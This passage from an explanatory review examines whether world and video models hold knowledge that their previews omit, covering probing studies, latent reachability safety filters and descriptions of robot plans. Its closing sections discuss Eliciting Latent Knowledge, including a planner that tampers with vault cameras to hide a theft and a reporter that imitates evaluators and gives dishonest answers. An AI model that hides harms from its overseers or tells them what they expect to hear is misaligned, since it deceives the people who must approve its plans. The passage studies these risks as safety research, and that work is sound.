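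They studied three video diffusion models, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. In such a model, an autoencoder compresses each video into a smaller array of numbers, the video latent. To generate a video, the model starts with random noise of the same size and removes the noise in steps. At each step k, a transformer, a network of about 30 successive blocks, computes a direction of change v for the current array Z:

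Zₖ₊₁ = Zₖ + Δt · v(Zₖ, tₖ)

Here t is the position along the path from noise to video, and Δt is the step size. This procedure produces new videos, so it does not reveal what the blocks would compute for an existing one. Esmati and colleagues therefore started from the latent of an existing video and ran the procedure backwards:

Zₖ ≈ Zₖ₊₁ − Δt · v(Zₖ₊₁, tₖ₊₁)

The backward step is approximate because an exact step would require v at the earlier point, which is still unknown. With 100 steps, running the recovered noise forwards reproduced the original video with minor flaws.

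The videos came from IntPhys and InfLevel, another benchmark that pairs possible events with impossible ones. For each block, the researchers averaged the activations over the whole video and trained a linear probe to tell possible videos from impossible ones. They tested the probes on the 40% of the data they had held back, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Input to the probe | Average accuracy |
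|---|---|
| WAN-1.3B, transformer blocks | 81.27% |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, encoder blocks | 71.36% |
| Video latent, before the transformer | 50% |

The figures for the two models are averages over all blocks. WAN-1.3B was measured halfway between noise and video, and its best block reached 88.9%. V-JEPA 2 had seemed more likely to do well because it learns by prediction, while WAN-1.3B learns only to remove noise. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the transformer constructs the physical signal itself, and they write in their subtitle that video diffusion models "know more than they show".

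The generators did no better overall than the encoders on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with photorealistic scenes and moving cameras. Every model scored between about 55% and 68%. The probe results depend on an accurate backward run. With 20 steps instead of 100, WAN-1.3B still reproduced the videos fairly well, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%.

The larger gap, which concerns the subtitle, is that the experiment probed existing benchmark videos, not ones WAN-1.3B generated. It shows that the model's activations distinguish possible from impossible events in those videos, but not what the activations contain when the model itself generates a cup that vanishes. They might mark the event as impossible, or the model might make the mistake because nothing in its activations marks it.

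Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, trained a small classifier for each of three video generators. Each classifier used the generator's internal activations to predict whether people had judged the generator's own videos plausible. Given one plausible and one implausible video, the classifiers ranked the plausible one higher 66 to 68% of the time. This is a weak signal, and one generator had only 343 labelled videos.

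In *Proprio*, Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues (2026) added noise to a video and measured the generative model's error in predicting the direction back to the original. In 82.2% of pairs, the error was smaller for a real video than for the model's own version with a physical failure. But real and generated videos differ in many ways besides physics, and the comparison did not include generated videos without failures. In a separate test, human raters judged the video with the smaller error more plausible in 67.3% of comparisons.

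Both studies computed their scores from finished videos, so the failures they detected were present in the output, even if using the model made them easier to detect.

### What a probe can prove

A probe with many adjustable numbers can fit patterns unrelated to the property of interest. A control task tests for this by training the same probe on meaningless labels. If the probe still scores well, its original score reflects the probe more than the model. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, ran such a control when they probed three video generators for quantities such as speed, momentum and gravity. They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. After they shuffled the correct values across videos, the average R² was −0.06, so the high scores on the real values were not an artefact of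 the method.

A control task does not show which property a successful probe has detected. Tang and colleagues found that activations clustered strongly by the generator that had made each video, so a probe could score well by recognising a generator that makes many mistakes. They ruled out this shortcut by training a separate probe on each generator's videos. These probes ranked between 53% and 71% of pairs correctly, so some of the signal remained in every case, though very little in the weakest.

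A model may also not use information that a probe can decode from it. In a two-room navigation task, LeWorldModel matched or beat another model, PLDM, on every probe of physical quantities but planned less well. Maes and colleagues suspect that the predictor or the planning procedure is the cause. *PhyLatent* (2026) likewise describes decodability and usefulness for planning as related but not identical.

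To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and observe the effect. Esmati and colleagues added noise to the output of one transformer block at a time while the model regenerated 180 plausible scenes. They then ran each new video backwards and used their probes to measure how much plausibility it had lost. In WAN-1.3B, noise in the first nine blocks reduced plausibility the most, although the probes had worked best on block 22. The generated video therefore depends most on different blocks from those where plausibility is easiest to read.

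This experiment is less specific than it may seem because noise in an early block disturbs every later computation, including those for colour and shape. It also measures the damage with the same probes whose meaning is in question. Kneifl and colleagues made a more targeted change by adding the pattern of activations that their probe associated with a rolling direction, and the object in the generated video rolled the other way. This is good evidence that these activations affect the output, but it does not show that any generator uses a signal for "impossible" to avoid mistakes.

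### Reading the output as carefully as the layers

Ghorbani looked for hidden physical knowledge in models that generate human movement and found almost none. Such a model computes its estimate of the finished motion from its activations and other inputs, so a probe on the activations may outperform a readout of the estimate only because the activations are easier to read.

In the experiment by Esmati and colleagues, the model computed every activation from the video latent and the text prompt. The activations distinguish possible from impossible videos and the prompt presumably does not, so the video latent must also contain that information. The probe's 50% score on the latent shows only that the probe could not use it.

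Averaging explains part of this failure. Suppose two videos are identical except that a ball is visible in the first half of one and the second half of the other. Their averages over time are the same, so no probe that uses only the averages can tell them apart. Keeping the frames in order was still not enough for a linear probe. Ghorbani made plausibility readable with the nonlinear step described earlier, which measures the size of each frame-to-frame change. Combining these sizes with the original values gave 79.6% on pairs of IntPhys videos, better than in any of 1,000 runs with shuffled labels.

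The transformer may still make plausibility much easier to recognise. Ghorbani's readout was right for only 62% of videos when it judged them one at a time. The figure for WAN-1.3B is much higher, at 81.27%, though the two are not directly comparable because the WAN-1.3B figure averages over two benchmarks.

For the main experiment, Ghorbani used generators that output a moving skeleton, so that the physics of every estimate could be calculated exactly from the joint positions. Ghorbani recorded 9,000 motions from two versions of the model MDM and from another model, MotionDiffuse, plus nearly 3,000 motions per model from prompts about jumping. The aim was to predict properties of the finished motion, such as the body's balance, after only 20% of the denoising.

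The results below are R² values for the 50-step version of MDM. For the tuned readouts, Ghorbani tried linear formulas and small neural networks and chose among them the same way for each input.

| Readout | Balance | Fall rate of jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated directly from the estimate | 0.784 | 0.152 |
| Linear probe on a layer | 0.850 | 0.374 |
| Tuned readout of the estimate | 0.889 | 0.351 |
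| Tuned readout of a layer | 0.863 | 0.427 |
| Tuned readout of both | 0.889 | 0.428 |

With a tuned readout, the estimate predicts balance better than the layer does, and adding the layer does not improve the prediction. A researcher who compared only the first two rows would miss this and conclude that the layers contain hidden information about balance. Across all three models, adding a layer to the estimate gained at most 0.01 for balance and for whether the body was in the air.

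A measured gain near zero could also mean that the method was too insensitive to detect a real one. Ghorbani tested this by hiding a small artificial signal in the activations. For balance, the method detected even a signal worth 0.005.

The fall rate of jumps, or how fast the body accelerates towards the ground, was an exception. Adding information from a layer raised R² by about 0.08 in both versions of MDM, and the text prompt did not explain the gain. The gain shrank to 0.04 when denoising was 40% complete and was below 0.02 by 60%. In MotionDiffuse, it started at 0.025 and vanished in one of two repeat analyses. Early in denoising, MDM's layers contained information about the coming fall that no tested readout could recover from its estimate.

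The "almost none" result applies only to the readouts that Ghorbani tried. A stronger readout of the layers could still uncover something, and Ghorbani added the tuned readouts only after seeing the first results. The models are also small and produce only skeletons. MDM computes its estimate from the last layer with a simple linear formula, so that layer can contain little information that the estimate lacks. A world model whose decoder is trained afterwards could contain far more information that its pictures lack, because its own training did not require the pictures to be complete.

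### Five checks before claiming hidden knowledge

Ghorbani recommends five checks for anyone who wants to claim that a generator knows more than it shows:

1. **Read the model's own estimate as carefully as its activations.** Researchers should tune both readouts in the same way, report how much each layer adds to the estimate, and plant an artificial signal to confirm that the method would detect a gain.
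2. **Compare cases that share a prompt or scene, and vary the amount of training data.** Otherwise a probe may score well by recognising the prompt. With 25 training prompts, a direct calculation from the estimate predicted balance better than a tuned readout of the layer (0.783 against 0.617). With 200 prompts, the order was reversed.
3. **Try simple transformations before declaring a property absent from the input.** The frame-to-frame changes in the video latent are an example.
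4. **Find out what makes the target vary.** In the main data, at least three quarters of the frames with a measured fall rate came from bodies that hovered without falling. A probe for gravity could score well there by recognising hovering, without predicting how fast anything fell.
5. **Compare early warnings with a check of the decoded preview.** Researchers who want to stop bad samples early should also report how much a perfect detector would save. For MDM it would have saved between 7% and 23% of the computing time, so even an excellent probe had little to offer.

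The check on the model's own estimate is the most important one for plan previews, because it tests whether a probe on the latent state would reveal anything that a careful reading of the preview would not. Esmati and colleagues did not make this comparison, and neither did Kneifl and colleagues, who compared activations with the model's input.

### Absent from the output, or hard to see in it

Esmati and colleagues and Ghorbani agree more than their titles suggest, since both find that a generator's activations contain physical information in an easily readable form. Ghorbani's results undermine the further claim that this information is missing from the input, and show that researchers should test whether it is missing from the output rather than assume so. Video generators may still have physical information that their videos do not show, because Ghorbani did not record a video generator's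 activations while it was producing its own videos.

Neither study tested for an unreported harm as defined earlier, where Y is what happens when the robot carries out the plan. Ghorbani's labels describe the finished motion, so they can be determined from that motion alone, and any gain from the layers has to vanish by the end. A preview can contain all the information needed for such labels and still omit a harm. For example, the activations might reflect a 30% chance that the glass breaks, while the generated video shows the glass intact and doesn't show the risk.

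Testing whether a world model's activations contain information about failures that its preview omits would require real outcomes. Researchers would record the activations while the model generates a preview, carry out the plan in a safe setting, and check whether adding the activations to the preview improves predictions of the result. Ghorbani proposes a similar experiment with a video generator, but the labels would come from the generated video.

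In the movement study, MDM often generates an ordinary walk in which the whole body hovers 7 to 12 centimetres above the floor for about half a second. A viewer could easily miss this, especially without a shadow on the floor, but a program can find it by measuring the height of the feet in the output. Only 20% of the way through denoising, a simple rule that flagged any hovering in the estimate caught 59% of the motions that would hover at the end, and 80% of the motions it flagged did hover.

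By the earlier definition, a harm that even attentive people overlook in this way is unreported. But it is simpler to remedy than a harm that the decoder has left out of the preview, because the developers can run an automatic check on the preview and highlight the problem without access to the latent state. No check of the preview can find a harm that the decoder has left out, so the developers have to read the latent state.

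## How can a latent state be read without the decoder?

A readout that bypasses the decoder can predict a single outcome, such as whether a bag will spill, whereas the decoder has to generate a whole scene. The readout may produce a number, a choice between plans or a sentence.

### Which states can still be saved

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained failure classifiers to recognise toppled blocks and spilled sweets. These failures are easy to see in a camera image but hard to define with a formula. The encoder turns each labelled image into a latent state z, and the classifier ℓ learns to return a positive number for safe states and a negative one for unsafe states. Training minimises the sum of two averages:

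average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z))

average over unsafe images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

The margin δ is a small positive number. A safe state adds nothing to the sum once its score reaches δ, and an unsafe state adds nothing once its score falls to −δ. Without the margin, the classifier could make the sum zero by returning zero for every state.

Such a classifier recognises a failure only once it has happened. A block that has begun to tip may still count as safe, even if nothing the robot does can stop it from falling. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use the classifier and the world model to compute a second number, the value V:

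V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. The maximum selects the robot's best action, and the minimum keeps the lowest score from the current state onward. Suppose a tipping block has a classifier score of 0.5, but the best available action leads to a state with a value of −0.6. Then V = min(0.5, −0.6) = −0.6, and the negative value means the robot can no longer prevent the failure. If the best action instead led to a state with a value of 0.3, V would be 0.3, and the robot could still avoid the failure by taking that action.

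Control engineers call this calculation Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. Latent states have too many dimensions for an exact solution, so a network learns V from rollouts in the world model, as in the pan robot's filter.

In one simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In a recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks started to tip, but the classifier didn't raise the alarm until step 28, when they had fallen. V would therefore help a viewer even if the decoder were perfect, because a short preview might accurately show two tilted blocks and leave the viewer to guess whether they were going to fall.

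Over 50 runs, a red block fell 20% of the time with a filter based on V, down from 36% without it, and the share of clean lifts rose from 64% to 80%. In a simpler driving task, Nakamura and colleagues could compute the exact answer for comparison. Working from camera images, the filter's fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting points where a collision was avoidable, compared with 246 for a policy trained on the car's true position.

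They then tested a real robot arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. They also deliberately trained a bad controller to lift the bag by its closed end. This controller spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder a good controller, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

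The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&Ms. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the M&Ms bags as similar objects, while the predictor had never learned how their stiffer material moves. Cao and Bansal point out that errors in the world model can carry over into V. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so its training data must include some failures.

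These experiments show that latent states can represent spills and falling blocks, but they did not compare the classifier with a decoded preview, so they do not show that a preview would have omitted these harms. The filter also intervened without indicating why. When a person steering the arm by remote control pulled the bag up sharply, the filter took over. Developers could display V to warn the operator, but the operator could not tell from a single number whether the danger was a spill or something else.

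*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a later use of the approach, a filter that helps a real Unitree G1 humanoid avoid obstacles while walking.

### Specifying a new hazard with a picture

A failure classifier covers only the kinds of failure in its labels, and adding a new kind requires recalculating V. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a hazard while the robot is in use. For example, if the robot sweeps chocolates across a table, the user supplies a picture of chocolates in the area that should stay clear.

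The encoder turns this picture into a latent state z_c. A small network called a projector, written p below, then transforms both z_c and the robot's current latent state z, and the failure score compares the results:

ℓ(z; z_c) = −similarity(p(z), p(z_c))

The similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A state counts as a failure if its similarity to the hazard picture reaches a threshold set by conformal calibration. During training, Agrawal and colleagues used random images from the world model's data as hazards, so the network that computes V learned to take the hazard as an input.

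The first test of AnySafe used a simulated car and 50 hazard pictures, each showing the car in a place it should avoid. The filter classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 94.2%, close to the 96.5% of a filter trained for one fixed hazard. Without the projector, balanced accuracy fell to 75.5%, and the filter classified 48% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 8% with the projector.

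On the real robot, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 sweeps towards forbidden areas. With AnySafe, the chocolates came closer than the permitted distance less than 2% of the time. For comparison, they trained three filters for three fixed areas. When the hazard picture showed a place between two of these areas, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the fixed filters did.

This flexibility depends on how the projector learned to measure similarity. Its training labels measured the distance between two positions of the car or of the objects on the table. If a user gave this projector a picture of a pan on a glowing hotplate, the filter would probably keep the pan away from that spot even when the plate was cold. Developers could train another projector on temperature labels, but it would work only if the latent state differed between a hot plate and a cold one.

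Mootz and colleagues group AnySafe's projector with classifiers on a frozen latent, and their Proposition 3(a) applies to both. If two situations have the same latent state, the projector treats them as equally similar to every hazard picture. In their maze, the planner's latent state barely encoded the block, so a user who supplied a picture of the ball touching the block would be telling the filter to avoid the ball's position in that picture, wherever the block was.

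A readout can lose information that the filter needs, as one of AnySafe's tests shows. AnySafe normally uses its projector only to measure similarity and gives the rest of the filter the full latent state. When Agrawal and colleagues supplied only projected states, the fallback policy kept the car safe from 50% of starting points instead of 92%. The projector had learned to compare positions and had dropped the direction the car was facing.

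AnySafe also assumes that the hazard picture resembles images from the world model's training. If a user photographed a broken glass but the training images contained none, the user would have no reason to trust the resulting similarity score.

### Choosing between unfinished driving paths

Diffusion driving planners generate a path from random noise, so they can produce several paths for the same scene. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the activations of three planners, Alpamayo 1.5, ReCogDrive-IL and HDP, reveal which path will turn out best. These planners output a path instead of a forecast of the whole scene, so their activations serve as the latent state here.

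For each scene, the planner ran the first denoising step on 16 candidate paths. A linear probe then used the planner's activations to predict how good each finished path would be, and the planner completed only the candidate with the best prediction. For Alpamayo, the probe predicted the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the planned path and the recorded path. For the other planners, it predicted a score out of 100 that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

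| How the path was chosen | Alpamayo, one camera (error) | Alpamayo, four cameras (error) | ReCogDrive-IL (score) | HDP (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.76 m | 1.98 m | 86.07 | 88.61 |
| Probe after the first step | 3.09 m | 1.72 m | 87.11 | 89.11 |
| True quality of the first preview | 3.41 m | 1.45 m | 86.15 | 88.75 |
| Best finished path | 1.67 m | 0.68 m | 90.09 | 90.87 |

The probe reduced Alpamayo's error by 17.8% with one camera and 13.4% with four. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on labels shuffled among the candidates in each scene. Those probes chose worse than chance, so the gain depended on a real link between the activations and the candidates' quality.

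In three of the four settings, the probe also beat the selector in the third row, even though that selector used the exact quality of each early preview. The previews were unfinished paths, and a path that looks good after one step can get worse in later steps, so this result does not show that the planner's final output hides anything.

A comparison with finished paths is more informative. Zhang and colleagues trained other readouts on the coordinates of the finished paths, and the probe on early activations outperformed the best of these in the same three settings. But these readouts received only the coordinates, while the activations also reflected the camera images. A person who sees the path drawn over the road has both kinds of information.

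The probe was much less reliable at comparing individual paths. Given two candidates, it picked the better one 64.7% of the time for Alpamayo with one camera and 59.2% with four. The figure was 55.6% for HDP and 48.7%, slightly below chance, for ReCogDrive-IL. The average result can still improve if the probe avoids very bad paths and mostly confuses similar ones.

Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average of the 16 candidate paths from both the activations and the quality labels, so the probe can only compare paths within a scene. If all 16 led to a collision, it would still choose one of them without warning the driver.

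Quality is also not the same as safety, because a path that brakes early for a cyclist may be farther from the recorded path than one that passes too close. When Zhang and colleagues ran Alpamayo in a driving simulator, the probe improved the overall driving score, and the car left the road less often. Collisions went from 40 to 41 in 300 runs with one camera and from 12 to 14 with four. These differences are too small to show that the probe made collisions more likely, but they give no evidence that it prevented any. Developers could train the same kind of probe on collisions and use its output as an alarm.

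### Descriptions in words

A language model can be trained to describe a predicted problem from latent states, without decoding them into images. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called FOREWARN. The system proposes six ways for a robot arm to pick up a cup, and a Dreamer world model predicts 64 steps for each. An added layer converts every fourth latent state into a form that a Llama 3.2 language model can take as input. The researchers wrote descriptions of recorded robot movements and trained the added layer and the language model to produce them from the latent states. The language model describes each of the six plans, then uses the descriptions to pick the one that best fits the user's request.

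In tests with a cup and a bag of chips, 82% of the descriptions matched what the robot did. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 35% right from the decoded pictures. Much of this gap isn't due to the decoder, because GPT-4o reached only 52% with real camera images of the same movements. Wu and colleagues had also trained their own model on these tasks, but had not trained GPT-4o on them. A fairer test of the decoder would train their language model on decoded pictures.

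The descriptions proved most useful when the user's request changed. Wu and colleagues compared FOREWARN with a classifier that had learned to predict success directly from the latent states. The table shows how often the robot succeeded:

| | Cup | Bag | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, classifier | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Original request, FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| New request, classifier | 0% | 10% | 20% |
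| New request, FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 60% |

In the new cup task, the user explained that the handle was covered with oil. The classifier had learned to select the handle, so it kept choosing the wrong grasp. FOREWARN's descriptions included where the robot would hold the cup, and the language model could infer that an oily handle was a bad choice. The world model didn't need to represent the oil because the user had mentioned it.

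FOREWARN describes only the most likely future for each plan, so it can omit an unlikely accident, just as a single video can. Wu and colleagues traced most of the system's failures to inaccurate predictions by the world model.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same group, returns to decoding the predicted latent states into images, which Google's Gemini then describes. Anything the decoder omits is therefore missing from Gemini's input. The system adds the option "none of the above" and uses conformal calibration to decide which descriptions might fit the request. If several fit, the robot asks the user a question, and if none does, it asks for help. When instructions for placing a cup in a bin were ambiguous, asking questions raised the success rate to 65%, from 50% with FOREWARN.

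The calibration aims to include every suitable option in at least 85% of cases, but this guarantee covers only the choice between descriptions. Yuan and colleagues assume that the world model's predictions match what will happen and that the descriptions are "correct and complete". If a plan would knock over a glass but its description omitted this, the system could approve the plan without violating the guarantee.

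### Telling a faithful description from a plausible one

A language model can produce a convincing sentence about a robot and a cup without using the latent state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) investigated a similar problem in systems where one language model describes the activations of another. The questions included which currency is used in a country mentioned in the text. With Llama 3.1, the better of two description methods answered 64% correctly, and the same model also scored 64% when given the original text and no activations. Ministral did better without activations, scoring 68% against 61%.

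A high score on such questions therefore does not show that a description reveals anything about the activations. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the describing model knowledge that the other model lacked. The describing model often answered from that knowledge, even though the activations it was supposed to describe could not have contained the answer.

Wu and colleagues ran a control of the first kind for FOREWARN. They trained the same language model to describe each plan from the current camera image and the planned movements, without the world model. Only 37% of its descriptions were correct, compared with 82% for FOREWARN. This large gap is good evidence that FOREWARN's descriptions draw on the latent states, but its exact size is less certain because the two versions' training settings differed.

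However, Wu and colleagues scored the descriptions against what the robot actually did. A faithful description should match the forecast even when the forecast is wrong. Suppose the world model predicts that the robot will lift the cup, but the cup slips. A language model that wrote "the cup slips" because cups often do would misreport the latent state, yet score higher than one that described the forecast accurately.

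Developers could test whether a description reflects the latent states by keeping the scene and the request the same and swapping in the latent states of a different plan. A faithful description should change to match the new plan. They could also collect cases where a probe shows that the world model's forecast was wrong, and check whether the description follows the forecast or the more plausible outcome.

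A viewer who sees only a single sentence on a screen can't run these tests. They could ask the robot to describe a plan they know will fail, such as pushing the cup off the table, and check whether the description mentions the fall. If it does, that is only weak evidence that the robot would also mention rarer harms.

Even a faithful description can leave out the harm. The sentences that Wu and colleagues wrote for training focus on how the robot grasps an object. A model trained on them is unlikely to mention a glass that tips over in the background, even if the latent state represents it. To measure such omissions, developers would need to collect rollouts in which a probe detects the falling glass and count how many of the descriptions mention it.

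## Can a system be trained to report what its world model knows?

A probe or failure classifier covers only the harms its developers chose in advance. A more ambitious aim is to train a system that answers any plain question about a predicted plan. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed whether training can produce such a system. They say a model "knows" a fact, roughly, when its computation tracks the fact and relies on it to make good predictions.

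### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. A world model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a planner searches for actions that would get a good rating. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they have to rely on the video.

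Under some plans, the diamond disappears while the camera still shows it, for instance because someone has tampered with the camera. Such a plan gets the same rating as one that protects the diamond, so the rating does not steer the planner away from it.

The predicted video may be completely accurate, because the real camera will also show a diamond. The preview omits the theft because it predicts what the camera will show, not the state of the world, so a sharper decoder would not help. Extra cameras might help. Christiano and colleagues consider them sensible but don't want safety to depend on sensors that a powerful planner may find ways to fool.

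One proposal is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the world model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer was "no", people could reject the plan without understanding how the diamond would be stolen.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to collect scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and to reward the reporter for giving the same answers as they do. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

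- **The direct translator** converts the world model's internal variables into terms that people use. If the world model tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers from that.
- **The human simulator** takes the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Their answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" differ only when the video misleads people:

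| What happens | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A visible theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A theft hidden by tampering | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data exclude hidden thefts because people could not label them reliably. If one were included by mistake, people would label it "yes", and training would favour the human simulator. A human simulator could be worse than no reporter, because it would add a spoken assurance to a misleading video. FOREWARN's language model also learned from descriptions that people wrote, so it might have learned to repeat any mistakes they made.

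### Two proposed fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can describe a plausible situation where it fails. Their counterexamples show that a method could produce the wrong reporter, but not how often it would.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator's label is correct, so training now penalizes a reporter that imitates the observer but not the direct translator.

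However, training could produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It fails only when the planner finds an attack that no person would understand, such as one that corrupts the computer's memory through an unfamiliar property of its transistors. Better labels make the imitated person more knowledgeable, but training on them can still produce an imitator rather than a direct translator.

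Another proposal is to penalise reporters that read late stages of the world model's computation. The world model may compute that a thief takes the diamond before it computes every later frame of the video. The direct translator can answer at that point, but the human simulator needs the remaining frames, because a later clue, such as a tear in a fake screen, might reveal the theft to a viewer. Training could therefore penalise the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the internal values it reads, as well as for its own computation.

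In the counterexample, the world model can determine what people will believe before it determines what will happen. A thief first tampers with the camera perfectly and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief controls the camera, the world model can predict that viewers will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will stay or that viewers will believe it stays. If this shortcut saves computation on the training data, the penalty favours it over the direct translator.

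The same problem could affect a probe trained on people's judgements of previews. Even if the probe reads the latent state before the decoder, it may detect what the viewer will see rather than the harm itself, because that state can also contain information about what the preview will show.

Christiano and colleagues found counterexamples to their other proposals too, but they did not prove that every method must fail. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

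### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee an honest reporter. The paper uses causal influence diagrams to describe the problem. The variables in these diagrams are facts about the world, decisions and a score. Arrows show which variables influence others, and an arrow into a decision marks information the system has when it decides.

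Their introductory example is a system that answers questions about the weather:

Y → M₁, M₂, M₃

Q, M₁, M₂, M₃ → D

Q, M₁, M₂, M₃, D → U

Y is whether the sun was shining. The measurements M are temperature, rainfall and wind speed, Q is the question, D is the system's answer and U is its training score. Sunshine influences the measurements, so the system can make an informed guess about Y. But the developers don't measure sunshine, so the score cannot depend directly on whether an answer about it is true, and the diagram has no arrow from Y to U.

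The diagram also describes changes in circumstances. The reports might come from a hotter country, or the wind gauge might jam and always show zero. Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable if it chooses the answers with the highest expected score under every such change. They call an answer y honest if the system's own model A of the world considers no other value more likely:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every ŷ

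An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee relies on an assistant who is right 99% of the time and the assistant is wrong. But if a system is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its answer is honest exactly when it is true, so rewarding true answers looks like a promising way to train for honesty.

The difficulty is that someone or something has to decide which answers are true. Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator E, and the system scores 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. Their example is an engineer who correctly labels ordinary computer code as working or faulty but would miss subtle faults in code written to deceive. The theorem has three main conditions:

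- The training score rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator is always right in the training situations but wrong in at least one situation outside them.
- The training method is indifferent between systems that answer optimally in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable true answer and giving the answer the evaluator would give:

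1. In the training situations, the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are optimal for both goals.
2. Consider a system with an accurate model of the world that always pursues the goal of matching the evaluator. It answers optimally throughout training.
3. The training method is indifferent between optimal systems, so it may produce this one.
4. In a situation where the evaluator is wrong, this system gives the evaluator's answer even though its own model considers another answer more likely. By the definition above, it is dishonest.

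If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, copying those mistakes earns a higher score than honest reporting does. So under some additional technical conditions, every robustly capable system simulates the evaluator.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system's model contains the same variables as the real world and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They therefore set aside the possibility that a world model may make its predictions using concepts that correspond to nothing in human language, a problem that Christiano and colleagues consider central.

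### What the theorem leaves open

The proof relies mainly on the condition of indifference, which says that training may produce any system with a perfect score. If one of those systems is dishonest elsewhere, training may produce that one. The title suggests a broader result. The theorem shows only that training is not certain to produce an honest reporter, and it would still hold if 999 of 1,000 training runs produced one.

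The theorem also does not cover methods that choose between reporters by how they compute their answers. The penalty on late stages is such a method, so the argument against it depends on a separate counterexample. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which analyse a model's internal computation, to provide feedback during training.

Early evidence does not show that recovering what a model knows always requires access to the model's internals. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, researchers trained a language model to describe a secret word without saying it. According to a summary from MATS, a research programme, methods that read the model's internals and methods that did not were both effective at recovering the word. The researchers describe this as a proof of concept, and a single hidden word is much simpler than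 the consequences of a plan.

Developers can also improve the evaluator. For the pan robot, they could label each training plan with the infrared camera's reading. A reporter that imitated someone watching the colour video would then give wrong answers whenever the wax was too hot but looked normal. However, the reporter could still learn to predict the infrared reading instead of the wax's temperature. The two would differ only if something covered the infrared lens or otherwise disturbed the reading. That risk is modest for a robot that can only raise and lower a pan, but serious for a planner that can search through thousands of ways to interfere with its sensors.

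### What an honest "no harm" can mean

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge presupposes that the model has the knowledge. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues list features that together strongly suggest that a model knows a fact: the fact affects which predictions are good, and part of the model's computation tracks the fact and thereby improves the predictions. In the vault example, they argue that the world model could not have predicted the outcome of a complicated plan so accurately without tracking the tampering.

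A direct translator works from the latent state, so the data processing inequality limits it just as it limits a decoder. If the latent state doesn't represent a harm, the translator's answers contain almost no information about it. A complete solution to the problem would therefore let people learn about unreported harms by asking, but not about unrepresented ones. A latent state may contain information about a harm by accident, without the model using it for any prediction. Such information isn't knowledge in ARC's sense, so a solution might not report it, although a probe could still find it.

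A world model could stop representing even the theft of the diamond. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that tampers with every sensor and feeds them the data they would have recorded if the system had done nothing. A direct translator should still report whether the diamond is later stolen. But after the tampering, the sensor data are the same with or without a theft. Tracking the diamond any further would not improve the predictions of a world model trained only to predict those data, so its latent state may contain no answer to translate.

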